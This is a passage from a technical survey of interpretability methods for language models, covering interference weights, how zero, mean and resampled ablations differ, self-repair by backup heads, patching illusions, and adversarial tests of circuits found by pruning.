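Even when every unit has a clear meaning, the connections between units can be misleading, as Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic showed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). Their one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They calculate "virtual weights", which describe how strongly one unit affects another through the stream. For example, the virtual weight from an input token to an output token is the dot product of the vector the input token writes and the vector the output token reads.

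With 4,096 tokens sharing 256 dimensions, some of these dot products will be large by accident. The cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.06, but the largest of 4,096 such cosines would be around 0.2. In the small model, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" favors "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse, and Turner and colleagues call it an interference weight.

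They score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause, and helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh it. Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" and "E" first, which are sensible continuations of words in capitals. But large weights are not always misleading. For a transcoder latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favor parts of Chinese characters and are helpful.

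Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But writing out every connection turns the original model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 30% is still about 100 million weights, or 34 times the original number. Nearly half of the weights Turner and colleagues sampled were helpful on average, so a better filter would probably still leave a large number. They suspect that the choice of units is the problem, and that the same model could be sparse if researchers described it with different ones.

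Turner and colleagues considered the model's neurons polysemantic and replaced them with a transcoder, so this result isn't evidence for or against neurons. But the connections from input tokens to output tokens don't pass through the transcoder, so the interference there can't come from a flaw in a learned dictionary. Neurons also write to and read from the residual stream, so someone who draws a circuit from the dot products between their writing and reading directions can make the same mistake. The same is true for VPD's subcomponents.

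### What would decide between native and extracted units

The existing figures for VPD subcomponents and neurons aren't directly comparable. VPD needs 205 subcomponents per token, while the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 14,000 neurons. But that model is four times as large as the one VPD was applied to, and VPD's loss rose by 8.5%, about three times the rise allowed for the neurons. Researchers would need to compare both on the same model, with the same rise in loss allowed. In a closer comparison, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. If that holds for more behaviors and models, a dictionary of activations would need some other advantage to justify its reconstruction error.

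A learned dictionary may have an advantage in detecting specific things. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases, transcoder latents detected most of the phrases and neurons almost none. A group of neurons might do better than one neuron, so a fair test would allow groups, count the neurons in each, and check whether a description of the group predicts its effects on unfamiliar text.

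Researchers can test whether a method recovers a model's units by using a model whose units are already known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a language model whose MLP layers allow only a few active neurons. These neurons score 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, so researchers can check a dictionary against them and study how neurons become polysemantic when the model has less room. Recovering these neurons wouldn't prove that ordinary models have equally interpretable ones, but a dictionary that missed them would be hard to trust on other models.

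The choice can also differ from unit to unit. *DUNE* (2026) works on the output units of MLP layers. It groups the texts that activate a unit by which of the unit's inputs contributed, then splits its incoming weights into parts that add up to the original. A unit with only one pattern stays whole. For MLP layers, it seems sensible to start with the model's own units and split one only when the parts predict its effects better than the whole does. Attention layers have no neurons, and their heads are often polysemantic, so the case for extracted components is stronger there.

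## Removing single components to test their causal role

A component's activation record shows when it is active, and its writing direction shows what it adds, but neither shows whether the model's prediction depends on it. Researchers can test this with an ablation, but they have to decide what to remove, at which tokens, what to put in its place and how to measure the change. Each decision can alter the outcome.

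### How researchers run an ablation

To remove a neuron or an attention head, researchers overwrite its output while the model runs. To remove a latent i with activation f_i and writing direction d_i, they can subtract f_i d_i from the model's activation vector. This leaves in place whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error doesn't distort the result. To remove a weight subcomponent u vᵀ, they replace the weight matrix W with W − u vᵀ, which subtracts u (v · x) from the matrix's output for every input x.

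Changing the matrix removes the subcomponent at every token, while a mask can remove it at just one position. The two tests can give different results because attention carries information forward. If the subcomponent is missing everywhere, later positions also lose the information it would have contributed at earlier ones, so researchers can't tell at which token its removal caused the damage.

For a single prediction, researchers often measure the logit or probability of one token instead of the loss or the KL divergence. The logit can be misleading because, as Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) point out in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If an ablation lowers every logit by 1, so that "yes" falls from 5 to 4 and "no" from 3 to 2, the model's prediction stays the same. Measuring the difference between two logits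 avoids this problem.

Researchers also need a control, since almost any disturbance does some damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a test of school mathematics by about 41%. Removing five randomly chosen heads lowered it by about 6%.

### Zero, the mean or a value from another input

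Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, because the next layer's computation still requires one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) lists three common choices: zero, the component's average over many inputs, and its value on a different input (resampling). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds a fourth, a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. It also warns that zero is arbitrary, because nothing in training makes it a neutral state for a component.

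Suppose a component's contribution averages 4 and is 4.2 on one particular input:

| Replacement | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4.2 |
| Mean | 4 | −0.2 |
| Value from another input, here 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.7 |

Suppose a component outputs 4.2 on one input and 4 on average. Researchers can replace the 4.2 with zero (zero ablation) to test whether the model needs the component to contribute anything at all, or with 4 (mean ablation) to test whether the difference from the average matters. If later layers depend on a steady contribution of about 4, zero ablation will do great damage and mean ablation almost none. The damage from zeroing therefore wouldn't show that the component's output carries information about this input.

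*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) puts the same point in a formula. A component's contribution on input x is

c(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average and δ(x) the deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both terms, and mean ablation removes only δ(x). If σ is the standard deviation of c, the average squared change over many inputs is μ² + σ² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resampling. With μ = 4 and σ = 0.5, these come to 16.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Resampling causes a larger change than the mean because the borrowed value varies too, but it always inserts something that the component really produces.

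The choice between zero and mean ablation should therefore matter little for components whose average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models it covers, average activations are tiny, and the effects of zero and mean ablation have a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, average activations are often far from zero, and the correlation is 0.541.

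Single weights also average close to zero. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights of a Gemma model with the average weight in their matrix had almost the same effect as setting them to zero. Removing a whole subcomponent can still cause the problem, because subtracting u vᵀ from a matrix sets the subcomponent's entire output to zero, and that output can have a large average even if the individual weights don't.

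The five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B passed this check, since mean ablation lowered the score by about 36%, close to the 41% from zero ablation. A May 2026 post, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, describes a case that failed it. The goal was to find which attention head drives a latent in Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated words and phrases. Setting one head to zero cut the latent's activation by 57%, which on its own would suggest a simple circuit in which that head drives the latent. But replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, and no head in that layer reduced the latent under mean ablation. The post covers only one layer of one model.

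Resampling and mean ablation can disagree too. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 must continue a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. When they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on an altered prompt, three known "name mover" heads caused the largest drops in the right name's lead over the other name. Mean ablation of all three together slightly raised that lead, from 3.484 to 3.520 logits. The replacement value may not explain the disagreement, because the researchers also held all other heads at their original outputs in the first test but let later heads respond in the second, and those heads may have compensated.

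The choice of replacement value matters even more when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that 33% of predictions were preserved when the other components were replaced with zeros, but only 3% when they were replaced with resampled values. Zeroing also removes the components that lower the right answer's logit, which can leave that logit higher than in the intact model.

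### Two subcomponents that close a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues used ablations to study how their small model closes an angle bracket. After the text "< u , v" it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. They first estimated how strongly each subcomponent influences this prediction, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of its direct effect. The two largest positive influences came from one subcomponent in the last matrix of layer 3's MLP and one in the last matrix of layer 2's. They then removed each from the model, and finally both. The probabilities are theirs, and the other columns follow from them:

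| Removed | Probability of ">" | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | – | – | – |
| Layer 3 subcomponent | 0.158 | 0.389 | 1.24 | 1.86 |
| Layer 2 subcomponent | 0.243 | 0.304 | 0.81 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.046 | 0.501 | 2.48 | 3.22 |

One way to test whether the two components work independently is to add the falls from removing each alone and compare the total with the fall from removing both. The result depends on the scale, even with the same model and measurements. In probability, the single falls add up to 0.693, against a joint fall of 0.501, which suggests that the two components partly do the same job. In log-probability, they add up to 2.05, against 2.48, which suggests that each component partly compensates for the loss of the other. In log-odds, they add up to about 3.19, against 3.22, so the two seem independent.

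The probability scale is the least suitable here. The single falls add up to more than the 0.547 that was there to lose, so no pair of components with these effects could be additive. Log-odds suit the way the model computes its output. If z_j is the logit of token j, the log-odds of ">" are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = z_> − ln Σ_j exp(z_j), with the sum over all tokens except ">"

A component that adds 2 to the logit of ">" and leaves the other logits unchanged raises the log-odds of ">" by 2, whatever the token's starting probability. The effects of two such components on the log-odds add exactly.

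The close match is only weak evidence that these two subcomponents are independent. The layer 2 subcomponent also strongly influences layer 3 subcomponents that feed into the other one. Removing either should interrupt this shared route, so we would expect the joint fall to be somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate falls. The route may contribute little, or some other nonlinear effect may have offset the overlap, and one prompt isn't enough to tell which.

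Removing the two subcomponents raised the probability of other delimiters, such as ")". Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the model still represented that something was open, but no longer that it was an angle bracket.

To predict ">", the model has to carry information about "<" forward to the position of "v". Bushnaq and colleagues removed the attention output subcomponents at that position, one layer at a time. In layer 2, this cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02, while ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicted closing brackets, but mostly of the wrong kind. In layer 1, the same operation cut the probability of ">" to 0.015, and the most likely next token became the end-of-text marker, at 0.056. The two falls are almost equal, but the model seems to have lost different information in each case.

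The effect of removing a component also depends on which other components are active. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the layer 1 test in a reduced version of the model that kept only the 158 subcomponents they had found to matter for this prediction. The probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000. When they also let an adversary restore the most harmful combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents, the probability fell to 0.021.

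### A subcomponent that acts like a constant

Layer 3's attention had three output subcomponents among the 158. Removing two of them lowered the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the third essentially destroyed the prediction. A researcher who ranked subcomponents by how much their removal harms the prediction would put the third near the top and might look for its role in closing brackets.

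Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the subcomponent works like a bias, a constant that keeps activations at their usual size, rather than playing a sophisticated role, because it strongly influences many later subcomponents. If so, it resembles the invented component that averages 4, where the model needs the average even though it gives no information about brackets. Removing a subcomponent from the weights is a zero ablation, which can't distinguish a constant from a signal. Replacing its output with the average would be a better test, because the model should still make the same prediction if only the constant matters.

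Layer 2's attention output has a similar subcomponent, but removing all the others from that output reduced the probability of ">" to less than 0.001 under adversarial masks. Layer 2's attention therefore contributes something specific to this prediction, while layer 3's contributes little beyond the constant.

Another way to recognize a constant is to check whether its contribution stays the same when the task is absent. Chen and colleagues traced which components feed the known heads in GPT-2's name task, then repeated this on prompts where no name occurs twice. On those prompts, known members of the circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while components in layer 0 appeared almost as often as before. The layer 0 components contribute a great deal to every prompt, so a large contribution alone doesn't show that a component is involved in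 the task.

### Where weights, recordings and ablations agree

The clearest agreement in the small model concerns attention to the previous token. It involves the query and key subcomponents in layer 1 that are important on nearly every token. The score that a head gives to an earlier position is a sum over pairs of such subcomponents. Each pair contributes

(v_q · x_t) (v_k · x_s) (u_qᵀ R_τ u_k)

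where x_t is the vector at the current position, x_s the vector at the earlier one and R_τ a rotation that depends on the distance τ between them. The first two factors come from a recording. The third comes from the weights alone, and for this pair it is large and positive at short distances in several heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the layer's query subcomponents one at a time and averaged the attention patterns over many prompts. Removing this subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any of the others made no distinguishable difference.

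The three kinds of evidence overlap somewhat, since removing the largest term from a sum necessarily changes the sum. The ablation still adds evidence, because the remaining pairs or the softmax could have hidden the change but didn't. It also showed that the behavior spans several heads, which a study of the single best "previous token head" would have missed. Bushnaq and colleagues measured attention here, not the model's predictions. The bracket case suggests that predictions also depend on this query subcomponent. It was the only one kept in layer 1 at the position of "v", and without that layer's attention output the model no longer predicted ">".

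Chen and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether effects can be predicted without intervention. Their components are the embedding and the outputs of whole attention heads and MLP layers. They used recorded activations and the model's weights to calculate how strongly each component affects later layers. For later MLPs, the score is the length of the component's output after multiplication by the MLP's first matrix. For later attention heads, it is how much the component makes the attention scores vary across positions. Only the variation counts, because raising all the attention scores equally doesn't change the softmax output.

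They then subtracted the component's output from the input of either all later attention layers or all later MLPs, leaving the other route intact, and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss). They did this for 156 components in Pythia-6.9B. Within a source layer, the rank correlation between score and rise in perplexity averaged 0.86 for the attention route and 0.90 for the MLP route. In four smaller Pythia models, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

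This is good evidence that scores calculated from weights and activations can identify the connections that matter most. However, the correlations make the scores look more accurate than they are, because the researchers chose five components per layer, spread across the range of scores, and widely spaced items are easier to rank than close ones. With five items, swapping one pair of neighbors in an otherwise correct order lowers the correlation to 0.90. The scores also rank the damage but don't predict its size. The components are whole heads and MLPs, so the result doesn't show that the same calculation would work for latents or subcomponents, whose effects are much smaller.

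### Active components whose removal changes little

Another query subcomponent in layer 1 of the small model responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it is often strongly active where the model doesn't need it. According to the importance network, the model usually needs it after "it" or "there", as in "it was found that", but not after "he" or "she". A query affects attention only if it matches a key, and the two keys this subcomponent works with respond to words such as "it" and "there". In "he was excited", the subcomponent is active but has no matching key.

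*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports one of the largest ablation studies of latents so far. It covers latents tied to a single word or its variants, which make a good test case because the expected effect of removing them is obvious. The researchers removed each latent wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and measured the change in its own token's logit. As controls, they removed random latents of similar strength from the same dictionary. In 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and dictionary they tested across five models, removing the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did.

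That result establishes an effect but not its size. For latents tied to ordinary nouns, about half of the total, removal changed the token's logit by an average of −0.063. If the other logits stay the same, this lowers the token's odds by about 6%. Removal changed the logit by more than 0.1 in either direction for only 13% of these latents. Removing latents for numbers had a larger effect, averaging −0.522, or a 41% fall in the odds. Effects on the output also grew with depth. In Gemma-2-2B, removals in the last quarter of the layers did 13 to 30 times as much damage as those in the first quarter, depending on the dictionary.

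The measure may understate what the latents do, because the logits at a position are predictions for the next token. If a latent detects the word "cat" and is active on it, the study measures whether removing the latent makes the model less likely to predict a second "cat" right after the first. The model might use the same latent to predict "food" or "litter", and this test wouldn't detect that.

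The results also depended on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues removed a latent, read the altered residual stream directly as a prediction, and checked whether the token kept roughly its old rank. In the two models with LlamaScope dictionaries, the token did so for 96% to 98% of latents, so the latents that weren't removed still pointed to it. With most of the GemmaScope dictionaries, the figure was 62% to 71%. These dictionaries belong to different models, but the effects also differed when the researchers compared latents for the same tokens in two dictionaries of the same Gemma models. Ablating "the latent for Paris" therefore measures both how one dictionary divides up the information about Paris and how the model uses that information.

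*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that a selective latent can have a small effect. Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the final position of the name task in GPT-2 small. Each of the 16 names had a latent that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and nearly inactive when it was the wrong one. When a name was the right answer, removing its latent reduced its lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits, from a starting lead of 3.77. Removing the latent had almost no effect on prompts with other answers.

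| Latents removed | Average lead of the right name | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Accuracy understates the latents' effect here because an answer changes only when the right name loses its whole lead over the wrong one. A loss of 0.67 logits from a lead of 3.77 is too small to change the answer, but it halves the odds of the right name against the wrong one. Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer without being necessary for it. The rest of the activation evidently still identified the name, which is unsurprising because the 15 latents accounted for only 31% of the activation's variance.

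Among the ten latents that Munigety examined most closely, the most selective ones tended to have the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With ten points, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it does make it risky to pick latents by selectivity alone. Rewording the prompts gave a clearer reason for caution. When they became "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to", the average effect of removing a latent fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for the name Sid it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The latents were nearly as active as before, so recording their activations on the new prompts would not have revealed the drop.

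### What one ablation supports

A single ablation measures how much a chosen measure changes when researchers replace a component's contribution with a particular value, on particular inputs and tokens, while letting the rest of the model's activations change in response. If the change is clearly larger than for comparable random components, researchers can conclude that the measured output depended on the difference between the component's original contribution and its replacement.

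Damage from removing a component doesn't show that the researchers' description of it is right. The bias-like subcomponent was necessary for closing a bracket, but it probably had nothing to do with brackets. A description gains support only if it predicts where the removal will do damage, where it won't, and which outputs will change. Munigety's latents meet part of this standard, because removing one impaired performance on its own name but not on the others.

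Even when removing a component has a specific effect, researchers can label that effect too broadly. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one latent for French stopped Gemma 3 from producing French but left its comprehension intact. A researcher who tested only the model's writing might have concluded that it no longer knew French.

An ablation that has no effect supports even weaker conclusions about the component's role. The model may not use the component on these inputs, another component may have taken over, or the chosen measure may miss the change. The removed component could still do the job whenever it is present.

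Testing thousands of components can produce many false positives. If none of 16,384 latents had any effect and researchers tested each at the usual 5% level, about 800 would appear to matter. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes comparing paired runs with and without each latent and accumulating evidence until it is strong enough. The method limits the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass, and researchers can stop at any point without weakening that guarantee. It can establish which latents have an effect under the chosen replacement and measure, but researchers still need to study the size and meaning of each effect separately.

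## Why removal can mislead, and tests that remove many components

The effect of removing a component depends on which other components are still there, so even a carefully controlled ablation can give a wrong picture of what a model uses. Two small cases show how. In the first, two parts each supply the value 5 and the model outputs the maximum of the two. In the second, the rest of the model supplies 5, one part adds 5 and another subtracts 5.

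| Removed | Output with the redundant pair | Output with the cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| First part | 5 | 0 |
| Second part | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 5 |

Removing parts one at a time makes redundant parts appear to do nothing, while removing all the supposedly unneeded parts at once does the same for parts that cancel each other. Each test catches the mistake the other misses. With two parts, researchers can try all three possible removals, but the small model of Bushnaq and colleagues needs 205 subcomponents on an average token, which gives more than 10⁶¹ combinations.

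### Later layers that make up for a loss

Researchers discovered redundancy in real models when ablations did less damage than they expected. In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's answers in the name task to three "name mover" heads, and found that other heads took over when these three were removed. The same year McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later attributed part of this self-repair to the final rescaling step, just before the unembedding. If removing a component shortens the residual-stream vector, rescaling enlarges what is left. They attributed another part to late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and stop when that head is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu recount this history in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) and add that Rushing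 and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. In the intact model, the right name leads the other name by 2.57 logits. Removing all three name movers lowers the lead only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

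To find backups that nobody has identified yet, Gong and colleagues remove a known set S first and then see which other components have become more important. For each candidate u they compute

growth(u) = E(removing u when S is already gone) − E(removing u alone)

where E measures the size of the change in the logits, giving more weight to tokens that were likely in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone achieved 60%, and guessing would achieve 50%. When the researchers first removed three other heads that did about as much damage as the name movers, the figure fell to about 40%. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

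They also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. This lowered the right name's logit by another 0.90, which is good evidence that these heads make the repair.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, cites Gong and colleagues' work as a demonstration on nine models that dormant backups distort importance scores. That reading is generous, because the detailed evidence for dormant backups comes from GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues tested the other eight models only on induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what came next the first time. Adding the heads their method selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding each model's next-strongest induction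 heads in only five.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a part can look like a backup without switching on after a failure. Suppose one neuron adds 6 to a logit, and a later neuron takes that output as input and always subtracts a third of it from the logit. Together they contribute 6 − 2 = 4. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 4 instead of 6. The later neuron seems to have made up for a third of the loss, but it follows the same rule as before. They call such a part a counterweight.

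They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether short statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed this signal in steps. On their scale, λ = 1 is the signal's normal value, λ = −1 is its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is the midpoint. At each step they measured how much a later part contributed to the answer. A backup with a switch would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

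contribution = own + γλ, with γ below zero

Of the 81 later parts studied, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved in the same direction as the signal. Lines fitted to the parts' contributions at three values of λ predicted their contributions at two values in between, with a median error of about 9% of each part's range.

This is good evidence against a switch in these parts. But Ahmad and colleagues selected the parts because they write words related to truth and falsity, and studied only one task at one token position. They also applied the test to GPT-2's name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, and all seven acted as counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. The backup heads already contributed something in the intact model, and they contributed more as more name movers were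 removed. On either account, ablating one component measures its contribution minus whatever later parts compensate for.

### What patching and ablation measure

A component can also look unimportant even when no other component compensates for its removal. Khemais shows this by comparing ablation with patching, in which researchers replace a component's value on one input with its value on another. Suppose a score is the sum of two components, and its sign decides between two answers. Each component contributes 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so A scores 2 and B scores −1.

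| Change made on input B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B's |
| One component removed | −0.5 | B's |
| One component patched with its value from A | 0.5 | A's |

If c(A) and c(B) are a component's contributions on the two inputs, patching changes B's score by c(A) − c(B), here 1.5, and removal changes it by −c(B), here 0.5. Either change can be large when the other is small. In this example, patching suggests that each component can decide the answer alone, while ablation suggests that neither matters. Nothing here responds to the removal, so a weak ablation effect with a strong patching effect does not prove self-repair.

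Khemais also works out when removing a set of components leaves the model unable to distinguish two inputs. If their scores are g_A (positive) and g_B (negative), both become

(g_A + g_B) / 2

exactly when two conditions hold. The removed contributions to A and B must add up to zero, and nothing that remains may differ between the inputs. For example, let a constant supply 0.5 and let the removed components supply 1.5 on A and −1.5 on B. The scores were 2 and −1, and both are now 0.5. The model gives A's answer every time, so it is always right on inputs like A and always wrong on inputs like B. A researcher who saw only that accuracy had fallen to 50% might think the model was guessing.

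The theory assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged. This is often false in a transformer, because later layers use the output of earlier ones. Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial task. A version of the criterion that tolerates small errors covered only about one in ten pairs of inputs, although about four times as many pairs collapsed to one answer. Across 39 ablations, the theory's predictions were worse when the components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

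### Values the model never produces

An ablation can put a model into a state that ordinary text would not produce. The scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows how far a replacement value v is from the natural ones:

λ(v) = 2 (m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between a neuron's values on two matching statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. Suppose the neuron's value is 10 on a true statement and 8 on the false version. For the true statement, m is 9 and Δ is −2. A value of 8 gives λ = −1, the normal signal for "false", while zero gives λ = −9, nine times that signal. For the false statement, Δ is 2 and zero gives λ = 9, which strengthens the signal already present. Zero ablation would therefore do great damage on true statements and perhaps none on false ones, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the neuron matters only for recognizing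 truth.

Replacing the value with the average is safer but not always neutral. If the neuron's overall average is 9, mean ablation gives λ = 0 for this pair. For another pair with values of 12 and 11.8, the same average gives λ = −29. Although 9 is an ordinary value for the neuron, it is far from what either of these two statements would produce. Ahmad and colleagues found that both kinds of ablation sometimes went beyond the natural range in their four models.

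Bushnaq and colleagues are only partly right to say that working on weights spares them from choosing a replacement value, because removing a subcomponent completely is still a zero ablation. Their partial masks do help, since they test a range of values instead of one.

### An effect through an unused direction

Patching a direction can even change a model's behavior when the intact model doesn't use that direction. Khemais describes this as an illusion that passes the usual tests of both sufficiency and necessity. To see how this can happen, suppose a vector has three numbers (a, b, c), and later layers compute the score 2b + c from it. The vector is (1, 0, 1) on input A and (−1, 0, −1) on input B. In the intact model, c alone determines the answer, because b is always zero and later layers don't use a, even though a differs between the inputs.

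Now suppose a researcher suspects the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes a and b, and tests it on input B:

| Intervention | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction patched with its value from A | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Direction removed | (−0.5, 0.5, −1) | 0 |

Patching reverses the answer. Removing the direction gives A a score of 0 as well, so the model can no longer distinguish the inputs. Both effects occur only because the intervention turns a difference in a, which nothing reads, into a value of b that never occurs naturally, so the tests wrongly suggest that the model uses this direction. Patching a and b separately would reveal the mistake, because neither patch changes the score. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute the claim that patching acts through such dormant pathways.

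### "The princess lost her crown"

Similar problems arise when researchers keep a few components and remove everything else. After "The princess lost", the small model of Bushnaq and colleagues gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The model uses hundreds of subcomponents on a typical prompt, many of them for other predictions. To find those that matter for "her", the researchers froze the dictionary and learned new causal importance values for this one prediction, with a penalty for every subcomponent they kept. They first used plain masks, which keep each subcomponent in proportion to its importance and remove the rest. They then repeated the search with random and adversarial masks like those in VPD.

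Plain masks left only six subcomponents, in two pathways. Four carry the princess's gender. Two of these, in layer 0's MLP, respond to "princess". The other two, a value subcomponent and an output subcomponent in layer 3's attention, move the information forward to "lost". The remaining two of the six are in layer 2's MLP, where they respond to the verb and favor a pronoun. Removing only the attention output subcomponent from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

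This explanation is short and sensible, and one ablation supports it. The adversarial test gives a very different result. An optimizer can fully or partly remove any subcomponents outside the chosen set to make "her" as unlikely as possible.

| Subcomponents in the graph | Plain masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found with plain masks | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
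| 150, found with random and adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents can produce "her" when everything else is removed, but they can't suppress other pathways that favor different words. The adversary can keep those pathways and remove whatever normally suppresses them. Random masks alone did not prevent this problem, since a graph of 14 subcomponents that the researchers found with them also fell below 0.0005.

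"The prince lost his crown" gave similar results. The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, and the adversarial search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess graph at the same positions. Plain masks again left six. The ones that carry gender respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with these six, the model predicted "his". They suggest "his" is the default unless something contradicts it. The small graph is weak evidence for this, since it is the kind they warn against. The removal in the full model is stronger evidence, since it also changed the answer to "his".

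### Enough for the answer, or in use

The six subcomponents give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than agreement with the model, so it could raise the score by discarding whatever favored other words. The graph of 150 has the same defect, since it gives "her" a probability of 1.000 with plain masks, and only the adversarial test clearly separates it from the six.

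The smaller graph also seems to produce its answer differently. It contains no query or key subcomponents. With all of those removed, every attention score in layer 3 would be zero, so the heads would attend equally to "The", "princess" and "lost". In the larger graph, query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token direct attention to the previous token. The six subcomponents in the smaller graph don't need this step because their value subcomponent picks out information about "princess".

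The plain masks therefore show that six subcomponents can produce the word. The separate ablation shows that the full model relies on at least one of them. Neither result shows that the model uses only these six, and the adversarial test is strong evidence that it uses others too.

The graph of 150 subcomponents is also an incomplete account. Under attack it gives "her" 0.443 instead of 0.586, and the comparison favors it because the researchers had trained it against the same kind of attack. They argue that all 150 probably play some part, since the search would otherwise have removed them. But the number also depends on how strongly the search penalized each extra subcomponent. They traced only the main pathways through the graph and left the rest unexplained.

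### How much earlier work has the same problem

Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects any search for subnetworks that uses masks without an adversary, which they say includes a large fraction of earlier work. They did not retest those studies, and their own examples are a few prompts in one small model, but the general argument is still persuasive. Plain pruning removes everything outside the chosen set at once, so a set can give the right answer merely because the errors from all the removed parts cancel. A search may well find such a set, since there are almost a trillion ways to pick six subcomponents out of 300.

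Independent evidence comes from weight-sparse models, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) pruned to find the circuit for each task in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeats this with models trained on simple stories and finds several failures. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, where the sensible answers were "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".

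In a circuit for the real task, Drori found the same kind of shortcut as in the princess graph. An attention head that attends strongly to the name in the original model attends equally to every position in the pruned circuit. The circuit still gives the right answer because its remaining value nodes respond almost only to names. Other nodes changed meaning. For example, one that was active on male names in the original model was active on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model.

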